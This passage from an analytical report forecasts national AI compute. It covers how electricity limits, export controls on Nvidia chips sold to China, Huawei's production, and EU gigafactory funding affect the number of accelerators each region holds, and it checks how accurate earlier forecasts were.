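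The argument also holds for China as a whole in 2026. Huawei's expected output of 1.5 million accelerators would need about 2.3 to 2.7 gigawatts of IT power, or up to 3.8 gigawatts with cooling. China already has over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity, though much of it is used for other work or can't cool such dense racks. Doubling energy efficiency would free perhaps 2 gigawatts but wouldn't change the forecast in H100e.

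Plentiful electricity can add some compute when chips are scarce, because operators can run each chip at its highest power setting. Rubin racks have two settings, 190 and 230 kilowatts, and an owner with spare electricity but too few chips would choose the higher one.

The argument would weaken if China's chip production grew rapidly. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e a year by 2030. At the efficiency of the chips now in Horinger, one year's output would need 25 to 38 gigawatts of IT power, more than all of China's data centers have today. Huawei's chips will presumably be more efficient by then, and the power needed would depend heavily on how much more. The argument also doesn't cover the million or so H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, which depend on the grids of Malaysia and other countries.

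### Waiting for the grid in America and Europe

Nvidia's customers need far more new power than Huawei's do. Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia in 2026 is consistent with a mix of about 4.6 million Blackwells and 1.3 million Rubins, which would need roughly 18 gigawatts, including cooling. If 72% of them went to the United States, in line with its share since 2022, the country would need about 13 gigawatts for Nvidia's 2026 chips alone. US data centers will have about 56 gigawatts in total at the end of 2026.

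A company can build a data center in two to three years, but power plants and transmission lines take longer, according to the IEA. It lists gas turbines, transformers and grid connections among the bottlenecks, alongside memory and packaging. Many American developers therefore plan to burn gas on site. Such a plant needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data center uses, because it must cover swings in demand and breakdowns without the grid. Turbines are scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025. Only about a fifth of these on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building when the IEA checked.

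Still, a determined company can get power quickly without relying on the grid. SpaceX's AI business, then called xAI, began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had the first cluster running by October. It put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Horinger took 20 months to go from clearing land to its first AI building, even though its region has abundant energy. Scarce power seems to delay projects and raise their costs more often than it stops them.

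Pressure on electricity supply also varies widely by place. *Powering Intelligence*, a study for EPRI by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, projects that data centers will use 39 to 57% of Virginia's electricity by 2030. In its medium scenario, their share exceeds 20% in eight states. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could require 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's present peak demand, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. Developers will surely abandon many of those proposals, so the total is a poor forecast of demand, but it shows how long the queue for grid connections has become.

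Power shortages affect where chips go more than how many exist. Memory makers can't meet demand, so if Virginia or Britain can't power a chip, someone elsewhere will usually buy it. The world's total compute in 2026 therefore depends mainly on chip production, though the share in a country with a crowded grid depends on electricity. A large country such as the United States can also move projects between states, which a small country can't do.

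Where electricity limits compute, operators have a strong reason to buy the newest chips and retire old ones early. Replacing H100s with Rubins would give about 2.7 times as much 8-bit compute for the same chip power. The old chips might then go to a country with spare electricity, and a forecaster would have to move them from one country's stock to the other's.

Uncertainty about future efficiency also directly affects the compute forecast for such a country. Suppose the country can connect one gigawatt of AI data centers in 2030 and buy all the chips it wants. If efficiency improves 26% a year after Rubin, that gigawatt will support about 5 to 6 million H100e. At 40% a year, it will support about 8 to 9 million.

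## How much depends on policy and money?

Many countries can't buy all the chips they want, however much electricity they have. Chinese companies need permission from both the US and Chinese governments to import Nvidia's better chips, and either government can withdraw it at short notice.

### Nine scenarios for 2026

In October 2025 the US government was considering whether to let Nvidia sell China a new chip, the B30A. According to press reports, it had one processor die instead of the B300's two, with half the speed and about half the price. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that opposed the sale, estimated how much new compute the US and China would each acquire in 2026 under nine scenarios.

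IFP measured compute in B300-equivalents (B300e). It assumed that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300e in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000, and that 75% of the American chips not sent to China would go to the United States. With no exports and no smuggling:

> US lead = 6.89 million × 75% ÷ 167,000 = 31

In the other scenarios, China also gets some American chips. IFP calculated each result twice, because factories may or may not be able to make extra chips for China. One calculation assumes elastic supply, where factories make the extra chips and American buyers lose nothing, and the other assumes inelastic supply, where every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for everyone else.

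| American chips that reach China | US lead, elastic supply | US lead, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31-fold | 31-fold |
| 4% of all planned output, smuggled | 11.7-fold | 11.2-fold |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 45% of all planned output | 1.6-fold | China leads 1.1-fold |

The 26% figure was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% figure is similar to 2024, when several makers of chip factory equipment earned well over 40% of their revenue from Chinese customers who were stockpiling. The last row is an extreme case because it would also require Google and Amazon to sell China their own chips, which they mostly rent out.

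IFP's summary compares a 31-fold US lead over China under a ban with a lead of less than 4-fold if the B30A goes on sale. This comparison makes the ban look more effective by assuming perfect enforcement. With some smuggling, the lead under a ban is about 12-fold, and the more modest export scenario cuts it to 4-fold. When China has few chips, adding a small number also changes the ratio a lot. Smuggling 276,000 B300e cuts the lead from 31-fold to 12-fold, but the absolute gap shrinks only from 5.0 million B300e to 4.7 million.

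The choice of unit also increases the lead. IFP counts a B300 as 3.8 H100s because of its 4-bit speed, but at 8 bits it equals about 2.5. If all the American chips were B300s, the 31-fold lead would be about 20-fold at 8 bits.

IFP's figures cover only chips acquired during 2026. By the end of 2025, the United States had roughly 14 million H100e (72% of the 20 million sold), and China had about 1.8 million, excluding rented chips. With the 2026 chips added to those stocks, the American lead at 8-bit precision would be about 11-fold under a perfect ban. One year of exports would still cut it to about 5-fold if China bought 26% of Nvidia's output.

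### What the scenarios take for granted

Supporters of exports argue that American chips would take customers from Huawei and slow the growth of China's own chip industry. IFP replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand anyway, so losing some customers wouldn't reduce its output. It adds that Beijing can reserve customers for Huawei, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. This reply is convincing for 2026, because memory limits how many accelerators Huawei can finish. It is weaker for 2028 and later. If Chinese memory output grows as forecasters expect, Huawei may need revenue from more customers to fund its expansion. A calculation for a single year doesn't capture that effect.

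IFP's smuggling rate is very uncertain because it relies on CNAS's central estimate for 2024, whose 90% interval spans a factor of 45. Across that interval, IFP's method gives a smuggling rate of 0.5% to 22% of American output. Under a ban, the US lead would be 26-fold at the lowest rate and 3-fold at the highest. A badly enforced ban could therefore leave China with more chips than a limited legal trade would.

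IFP also assumed that Chinese companies would buy whatever chips Washington allowed. Beijing had just banned purchases of the H20, but IFP expected such restrictions to end soon or narrow because Huawei couldn't supply the market.

### The H200s that stopped in Hong Kong

President Trump allowed a different chip, the H200, which has about half the B30A's expected speed by IFP's measure. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government began reviewing export applications individually in January 2026. The government also charges a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

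Erich Grunewald, who made the higher of the two estimates of CXMT's memory output, forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300e in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. Legal imports of H200s would supply about 60% of this and Huawei's domestic production about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad through intermediaries.

If the H200s never arrived, the central forecast would fall to 128,000 B300e, below the bottom of Grunewald's interval. The H200s make the total 2.5 times as large, which matches three years of improvement in chip speed at the long-run rate of 36% a year.

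At IFP's conversion rate, Grunewald's forecast implies about 730,000 H200s. The next table compares that number with what the two governments allowed and what happened.

| | H200s |
|---|---|
| Implied by Grunewald's central forecast | 730,000 |
| US allowance (ten companies, up to 100,000 each) | up to 1 million |
| Beijing's reported limit | fewer than 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November 2026 | about 600,000 |
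| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, quarter to 25 October | roughly 45,000–60,000 |

US licences for Nvidia's H200 chips had little effect at first. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had licences. China let in the first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026).

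The sales figure in the table comes from dividing Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales by the 2025 price IFP cites, $40,000 to $55,000 per chip. At those prices, the stockpile in Hong Kong would be worth at least $24 billion, ten times the quarter's sales. Nvidia may still own most of the stockpile, which would fit its large stock of H200s at the end of 2025, or the sources may have overstated the stockpile's size.

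How accurate Grunewald's forecast looks depends on whether Hong Kong is counted as part of China, as it is under US export rules. With Hong Kong included, China obtained about 650,000 H200s, close to the forecast, and its total would be about 300,000 B300e if the other channels went as Grunewald expected. Without Hong Kong, China obtained perhaps 50,000 H200s, and its total would be about 140,000 B300e, just below the forecast interval.

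Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chips. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, a server with eight of them was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000), about three times the price a year earlier. But Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than rely on Nvidia's, according to the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, cited in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

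On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

A forecaster who watched only the H200 could still miss a large shipment. AsiaOne says ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that US rules allow, for over $35 billion. If each card were only as fast as an H20, at 0.15 H100e, the order would add 450,000 H100e, about as much as all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count. Beijing could block these cards too.

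### The new US rule on rented chips

On 19 November 2026 a US rule came into force to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in other countries, as BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, puts its purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- Suppliers need a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent company is based there.
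- Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, unless the final user is headquartered in the United States.

TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's throughput in teraFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. For B300s, the limit is only about 200 chips, fewer than three full racks, because the 4-bit speed of newer chips raises their TPP. Data centers that share work as a single system count as one.

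ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to 1.03 million H100e abroad, which added 56% to the compute in China. King (2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*) similarly thought that rented American compute could be adding over 60%. To keep a million H100e without licences, Chinese companies would have to spread them over about 1,350 unconnected data centers.

The actual loss will probably be smaller. The US government may grant licences, and the rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it may not apply to chips in American data centers. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. That exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance. The Commerce Department is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the rule.

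The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44–62 billion in 2027, according to Technopolis News. At about $45,000 per B300, that is 1.0 to 1.4 million chips, or 2.4 to 3.4 million H100e. Jefferies therefore seems to think Chinese customers would have rented far more new compute in 2027 than ChinaTalk believes they had in total. Kress expects other customers to buy the chips instead. If so, the rule would change which countries' companies use the compute but not the world's total supply.

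### Why a forecast should state its conditions

Either government can change the compute available to Chinese companies by more than a large improvement in hardware would:

| Change | Effect on compute available to Chinese companies |
|---|---|
| The US rule ends all foreign rentals | −1,030,000 H100e |
| Beijing admits the H200s in Hong Kong | +600,000 H100e |
| All of Huawei's 2026 accelerators are 36% faster | +320,000 H100e |
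| CXMT's HBM yield doubles in 2026 | +120,000 H100e |

Policy decisions also produce a different kind of uncertainty. An estimate of chip yield may be a little too high or too low, but a ban is either in force or not. Suppose China is sure to get 128,000 B300e from other sources, and there is a 60% chance that both governments allow 320,000 B300e of H200s and a 40% chance that one of them blocks them all. The average outcome is 320,000 B300e, the same as Grunewald's central forecast. But China would end up with either 128,000 or 448,000, and never with anything close to the average. (The odds are invented.)

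A more useful forecast would give one range if Beijing keeps the H200s out and another if it lets them in, with a probability for each. A reader who disagrees about Chinese politics could then change the probabilities and keep the hardware estimates. Once the government decides, the forecaster could drop the case that didn't happen.

Adding up the rows of the table would give the wrong total, because one decision affects another. If Chinese companies lose their rented chips, smuggling becomes more profitable and Beijing has more reason to release the H200s.

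Each condition also needs a date. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip licences. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. A forecast that treated the rule as permanent would have been out of date within four months.

### Turning money into compute

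Countries that face no export ban still have to pay for their chips. A forecaster can estimate what a budget will buy:

> compute = spending on equipment ÷ full cost per accelerator × H100e per accelerator

The full cost of deploying a chip is well above the chip's own price. IFP puts a B300 at about $53,000 and a server with eight of them at about $530,000, or $66,000 per chip. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that developers spend about $19 on networking for every $71 on servers, which brings the cost to $84,000 per chip, before buildings and power supply. At that cost, a billion dollars buys about 12,000 B300s, or 30,000 H100e. Using the chip's price alone would overestimate the number by almost 60%.

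If prices rise by 25%, the same budget buys 20% less compute. Prices can also differ sharply between countries. For example, H200 server prices tripled in China.

Dividing announced spending by today's accelerator prices works better for forecasting one small buyer's compute than the whole world's. While memory is scarce, extra money mostly raises prices or moves chips from one buyer to another. Adding up the results for every country could therefore give more accelerators than the factories can make.

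The sharp fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 made it harder to know how much companies will be able to spend, but it probably won't reduce the world's compute much in 2027. SK Hynix says its customers want more than twice as much memory as it can supply, so demand would exceed supply even if they all cut their orders by a third, unless many of the orders are duplicates. But the fall could change who gets the chips. Companies that pay out of profits can keep buying, while small cloud companies that depend on loans may have to give up their place in the queue for chips.

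Higher interest rates alone would do limited damage. For the same annual payment, a company repaying a loan over five years can borrow about 8% less at 9% interest than at 6%. Lenders refusing to lend at all would be a bigger threat. The fall in AI shares could also make chips scarcer around 2030 if memory makers see it as the start of another bust and cancel planned factories.

### What €30 billion would buy in Europe

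On 30 July 2026 the European Union invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", large data centers for AI. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that the plan relies on about €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. DW (2026) converts the total to $34 billion.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a preliminary presentation by the EU body running the tender, says public money will cover up to a third of spending on computing equipment. That share matches €10 billion out of €30 billion, so the table counts the full €30 billion as equipment spending. If a third of it went on buildings and power instead, every total would be a third lower.

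| | B300 at 2026 prices | Rubin at 2026 prices | Rubin Ultra in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per accelerator | $53,000 | $65,000 (guess) | $80,000 (guess) |
| With server and networking | $84,000 | $103,000 | $127,000 |
| Accelerators for $34 billion | 405,000 | 330,000 | 268,000 |
| H100e per accelerator | 2.5 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Compute | 1.0 million H100e | 2.9 million H100e | 2.6 million H100e |

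The choice between two chips on sale in the same year changes the result nearly threefold. In the middle column, a Rubin price of $50,000 would give 3.8 million H100e, and a price of $80,000 would give 2.4 million. The guess for 2028 allows for expensive memory, which would cancel the gain from a slightly faster chip. If throughput per dollar instead kept improving by 39% a year after Rubin, as it has in the past, the money would buy 5.6 million H100e in 2028.

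The 2028 figures are the relevant ones. Bids for the three large sites were due on 3 December 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the four medium ones to 4 February 2027, to give governments more time to commit money. The winners then have 18 months after selection to start operating, and they expand to full size later. Waiting would greatly reduce Europe's share of the world's compute. €30 billion of Rubins would equal about an eighth of Nvidia's output in 2026, but less than 3% of the nearly 100 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

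The official minimum sizes are much lower than these totals. EuroHPC JU asks for at least 75,000 H100-equivalents at each medium site and 100,000 at each large one, or 600,000 in all. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the same numbers but calls the chips "advanced AI accelerators". A reader who assumed these were Rubins would expect 5.3 million H100-equivalents, almost nine times as much.

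Bidders may well exceed the minimum, because the number of chips counts towards their score. The AION consortium plans more than 288,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) on about 200 megawatts, according to BeBeez. That is about 1.4 million H100e per gigawatt, which is plausible for a site with chips newer than Blackwell. Seven projects of that size would together have about 2 million H100e.

The EU has secured only about €1 billion of the public money, which member states are supposed to match. Most of the rest depends on an EU budget for 2028 onwards that governments haven't agreed on. If only the €1 billion and its match arrived, and private investors added two euros for each public one, the total would be €6 billion, enough for about 500,000 H100e at the 2028 prices in the table. The public money is also a promise to buy computing time once a site is running, so builders have to raise the money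 for the chips first.

Even then, European companies might not get to use all of the compute. According to EuroHPC JU's presentation, large foreign cloud companies can become major customers and run their share of the capacity themselves.

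## How have earlier forecasts turned out?

Detailed forecasts of national AI compute are recent, and several cover years that aren't over yet. The figures available for checking them are also estimates, which analysts revise as they learn more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI compute at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI now puts the total at the end of 2025 at 20 million, although the earlier figure may have covered a shorter period. A forecast of 18 million could have looked too high against the first figure and too low against the second.

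### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the hardware numbers, which don't depend on the scenario's predictions about AI itself. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and China's share to stay at about 12%.

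| End of year | Dean's forecast (H100e) | Later estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, about 16 million running |
| 2026 | 40 million | 46–52 million sold, 37–41 million running (projected) |
| 2027 | 100 million | – |

The 2025 estimates come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, which assumes that chips take three months to go into operation. Dean's figure lies between the two.

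The 2026 row is a rough projection. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e this year, and Broadcom shipped about 3 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the second and third quarters. Adding both to the 20 million gives 46 million, before counting any other chips. The upper figure assumes that the stock grows 2.6-fold, the rate that Epoch AI reported in November. Subtracting roughly the last quarter's sales gives the chips in operation. Dean's forecast for 2026 looks reasonable by either count. The 2027 forecast of 100 million may turn out too low, because the stock would only have to roughly double that year to reach it.

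However, the close match for 2025 is little evidence for Dean's method. By Dean's figures, the stock grew from 4 million H100e at the end of 2023 to 8.5 million a year later. Another year of growth at that rate would also give 18 million. The forecast for the end of 2027 will be a better test, because the same rate would give only 82 million by then.

Dean's growth rate combined a 1.65-fold annual increase in the total area of AI silicon with a 1.35-fold annual increase in compute per unit of area. Nvidia's figures suggest slower growth in area and faster growth in compute per unit of area. If four-fifths of the 4.5 million chips it sold in 2025 were Blackwells, which have two large dies each, its silicon area will grow only about 1.5-fold in 2026, while compute per die will grow about 1.6-fold. Together, these increase total compute 2.3-fold, which is close to Dean's forecast because the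 two errors nearly cancel.

Rubin explains some of the faster growth per die. Dean expected it to reach 6,000 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, or six times an H100. That was too high for 16 bits, where Rubin reaches about 4,000 teraFLOP/s, but too low for 8 bits, where it equals 8.8 H100s. Dean also expected Nvidia's leading chip of 2027 to carry 768 gigabytes of memory, three times Epoch AI's current estimate for Rubin Ultra, an error that doesn't show up in H100e totals.

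Dean's estimates for China look accurate if they are judged by the compute Chinese users have, including rented chips, but too high if judged by what Chinese companies own. Dean estimated that Chinese users had 14% of the world's compute at the end of 2024 and would have about 13% in 2027, assuming that they use half of the compute owned outside the United States and China. This fits ChinaTalk's later count, which comes to 14% of world sales when rented chips are included. But Dean also estimated that four Chinese internet companies owned 9% of the world's compute, while Epoch AI's ownership data put the share for all Chinese companies at just over 5%.

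A change of unit could make the 12% look right by accident. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share, in a footnote, at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips need more power for the same compute. This forecast draws heavily on the AI 2027 projections, so it isn't an independent check on them.

China will struggle to keep a 12% share of the world's AI compute through 2026. If the world has 46 million H100e at the end of the year, China would need 5.5 million, which is 2.7 million more than ChinaTalk counted. Huawei's expected output would supply 880,000 of those 2.7 million, and the H200s waiting in Hong Kong another 600,000. Smuggling, rented chips and smaller Chinese designers would have to provide the remaining 1.2 million while the United States is restricting rentals.

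### How many chips did Huawei make in 2025?

Published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by a factor of four.

| Estimate | Date | Huawei's AI chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mizuho Securities | May 2025 | 700,000 |
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 (all of China) |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 |

TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports Mizuho's figure. The agreement between SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI is little evidence that their estimates are right, because Epoch AI took its 910C figure largely from SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis's work was far more detailed than the lower estimates, but it was also published two-thirds of the way through the year.

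Bernstein, an investment research firm, provides a less dependent comparison. It expected 700,000 chips, half of them 910Cs and half older 910Bs. That is only an eighth fewer chips than Epoch AI estimated, but about a quarter less computing power (390,000 H100e instead of 530,000, at Epoch AI's conversion rates), because a 910C has more than twice the throughput of a 910B.

The Commerce Department's figure is too ambiguous to score. If it covered only chips made entirely within China, as Epoch AI suspects, it was much too high, because the 910C relied on foreign memory. If it covered all Chinese AI chips, it was too low by at least a factor of four. SemiAnalysis called the number "significantly off the mark" within three months.

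### SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026

SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's production to fall to 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026 as foreign memory ran out. Epoch AI now expects it to rise to 1.5 million, five to six times the SemiAnalysis forecast. Separating the chips by memory source shows where the forecast went wrong.

| Memory | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
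| Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM left from 2025 | None | 430,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Assumed none | 80,000 |
| Slower memory without HBM | Considered unsuitable | 750,000 |
| Total chips | 250,000–300,000 | 1.5 million |
| Total compute | 200,000–240,000 H100e | 880,000 H100e |

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI give nearly the same number of chips for Chinese HBM, but Epoch AI's figure implies fewer than half as many working stacks. This is because SemiAnalysis counted 910Cs, which need twice as many stacks as the 950DTs that Epoch AI counted. SemiAnalysis may have been too optimistic about Chinese memory, although it greatly underestimated Huawei's total output.

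Most of the error comes from the 950PR, which uses the slower memory that SemiAnalysis had ruled out. A chip can add to a country's compute without suiting the most demanding work, and Huawei found plenty of buyers for this one. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that even 750,000 units would fall short of demand.

SemiAnalysis's forecast is harder to judge on leftover memory. If every Ascend chip it counted in 2024 and 2025 used memory from the stockpile, the remainder would be enough for fewer than 40,000 more 910Cs under Epoch AI's assumptions about Huawei's share and packaging losses. SemiAnalysis would then have been nearly right. Epoch AI gets 430,000 because it subtracts only chips made since late 2024 and assumes that memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for 150,000 chips.

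SemiAnalysis's forecast applied only if smuggling stopped, so it is fair to leave out the 230,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to smuggled memory, which leaves almost 1.3 million. Epoch AI's number for the 950PR is a production target, and Huawei may miss it. If Huawei makes only half that many 950PRs, its total will be about 1.1 million, still four times SemiAnalysis's forecast.

Huawei's own plans were also too low, at least as the press reported them. In September 2025 Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips (Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). At two dies per chip, 1.5 million chips need 3 million dies, nearly twice the planned maximum. The plan would now look almost right only to someone who mistook dies for chips.

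### Why the Council on Foreign Relations' conclusion held

In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations used two sets of assumptions to argue that Huawei would produce only a few per cent of Nvidia's computing power.

| | Median case | Aggressive case | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
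| Nvidia chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | under 3% | about 4% | just under 4% |

The paper called 800,000 chips in 2025 "very aggressive", but similar estimates were already public. It listed SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. SemiAnalysis's September article gives 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, so the paper may have used the 2026 forecast for 2025.

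The mistake mattered little because Huawei was so far behind Nvidia. Doubling Huawei's 2025 output raises its compute from about 2.5% of Nvidia's to 5%. To reach even 10% in 2026, Huawei would need to make 3.9 million chips of the current average speed, 2.6 times as many as Epoch AI expects.

The aggressive case also probably overstated the chips' average speed. It assumed that all 800,000 chips in 2025 were 910Cs, although about a quarter were probably slower 910Bs. For 2026, it assumed that half of the chips would be 910Cs, whereas Epoch AI expects fewer than a third. Two million chips in that mix would have provided 1.3 million H100e, about 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate.

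Sales data from early 2026 are consistent with this. According to Epoch AI figures reported by The Wire China, Huawei made 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter, or half that share after adjusting for performance.

The forecast for 2027 is less settled. The Council on Foreign Relations expected Huawei's share to fall to 2%, assuming all its chips that year would be Ascend 950s. Huawei had scheduled the faster 960 for the end of 2027. But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version will now arrive three quarters early, though Huawei admits that supply can't keep up with demand. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) says the updated roadmap aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from fourfold in the previous one. If half of Huawei's chips in 2027 were 960s, each twice as fast as a 950, the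 aggressive case would give a share of 3% instead of 2%.

Epoch AI's own earlier work has a similar record. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) used figures of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2024 and a target of 400,000 for 2025. Epoch AI's later estimates are about twice as high for both years, but China still hasn't leapt ahead. Blablová and Rahman also suggested that Chinese chips could match Western ones in memory bandwidth as soon as the next generation if past growth continued, though they warned that export controls stood in the way. That more specific projection failed. Huawei's 950DT has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second and Nvidia's Rubin has 22, so Nvidia's lead grew from 2.5-fold to 5.5-fold in one generation.

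### Errors that recur

Forecasters who correctly identify a bottleneck often assume that companies will keep building the same product. SemiAnalysis was right about the HBM shortage but calculated how many 910Cs the available memory would allow, while Huawei switched to chips that need fewer HBM stacks or none. Nvidia may do something similar with Rubin Ultra. An estimate based on a scarce part should include a case in which designers use less of it.

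Hidden stockpiles can make forecasts too low or too high. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei's shell companies, enough for a million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis estimates that it made over 2.9 million dies. A forecast that counted only what Chinese factories could make would have underestimated output in 2025. But extending the growth of 2025 and 2026 into later years could overestimate later output, because Huawei can use the stockpiled dies only once.

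Several forecasters also misjudged Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations called China's refusal to admit some American chips "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". SemiAnalysis predicted that Beijing would change course once Huawei ran out of HBM, and IFP also expected the restrictions to end soon or narrow. A year later, most of the H200s bound for China were still in Hong Kong. SemiAnalysis's mistakes about Huawei and Beijing may be connected, since Huawei's use of other memory gave Beijing less reason to let Nvidia back in.

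Errors about policy and production can also cancel each other out. Grunewald's forecast for 2026 implied about 680,000 more H200s than had reached the mainland by November. But it included only about 300,000 H100e from Huawei's domestic production, while Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e, partly with foreign components. Such a forecast can get China's total nearly right while being badly wrong about where the chips come from, which would mislead anyone deciding whether to restrict imports or memory.

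Changes in the mix of chips cause smaller errors, but they affect almost every forecast. They explain much of the gap between Bernstein's and Epoch AI's figures for 2025, and they made the Council on Foreign Relations' aggressive case more generous than its unit counts suggest. Number formats have a similar effect, as Dean's prediction for Rubin showed.

Most of these forecasts of Huawei's output were too low, some by a factor of four or more. The exceptions were SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025, which Epoch AI partly adopted, and the Council on Foreign Relations' aggressive case. When a company is working around export controls, uncertainty may therefore extend further above the central estimate than below it. SemiAnalysis's range for 2026 was only 50,000 chips wide, and the later estimate is 1.2 million chips above the top of that range. A range that covers uncertain yields but assumes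 a fixed chip design and a single source of memory will usually be too narrow.

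## Which uncertainties matter most, and which conclusions survive them?

A forecast of national compute has many uncertain inputs, but two or three usually account for most of the error. Those inputs are different for China and the United States, and for a forecast of next year and one of 2030.

### Ranking the uncertainties

Forecasters can compare uncertainty across countries and units by dividing the high end of each interval by the low end. The top of ChinaTalk's interval for smuggled chips is seven times the bottom, while the top of Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs is 1.5 times the bottom. Comparing absolute widths can mislead, because the Google interval is the wider of the two, at 1.4 million H100e against 1.15 million. Ratios also suit compute estimates because many of the inputs multiply. For example, doubling the yield doubles the output of a factory of any size.

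An input with a wide ratio still matters little if it is a small part of the total. The last column of the table below therefore shows the highest total divided by the lowest when one input varies from its low end to its high end and the others stay at their central values.

The Chinese forecast is ChinaTalk's count plus the new chips Erich Grunewald forecasts for 2026, about 1.2 million H100e. The US forecast starts from the roughly 14 million H100e in the country at the end of 2025 and adds 72% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026, leaving out other companies' new chips. Two of its rows use the typical width of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*.

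| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Input | High ÷ low | Share of total | Highest total ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | New chips in 2026 | 4.0 | 30% | 1.50 |
| China | Remote access | 3.0 | 25% | 1.33 |
| China | Chips smuggled so far | 7.0 | 11% | 1.30 |
| China | Chips made in China so far | 2.0 | 22% | 1.15 |
| China | Legal imports so far | 1.4 | 11% | 1.04 |
| United States | New Nvidia chips in 2026 | 2.25 | 54% | 1.55 |
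| United States | Installed chips other than TPUs | 2.25 | 33% | 1.31 |
| United States | Installed TPUs | 1.5 | 13% | 1.05 |

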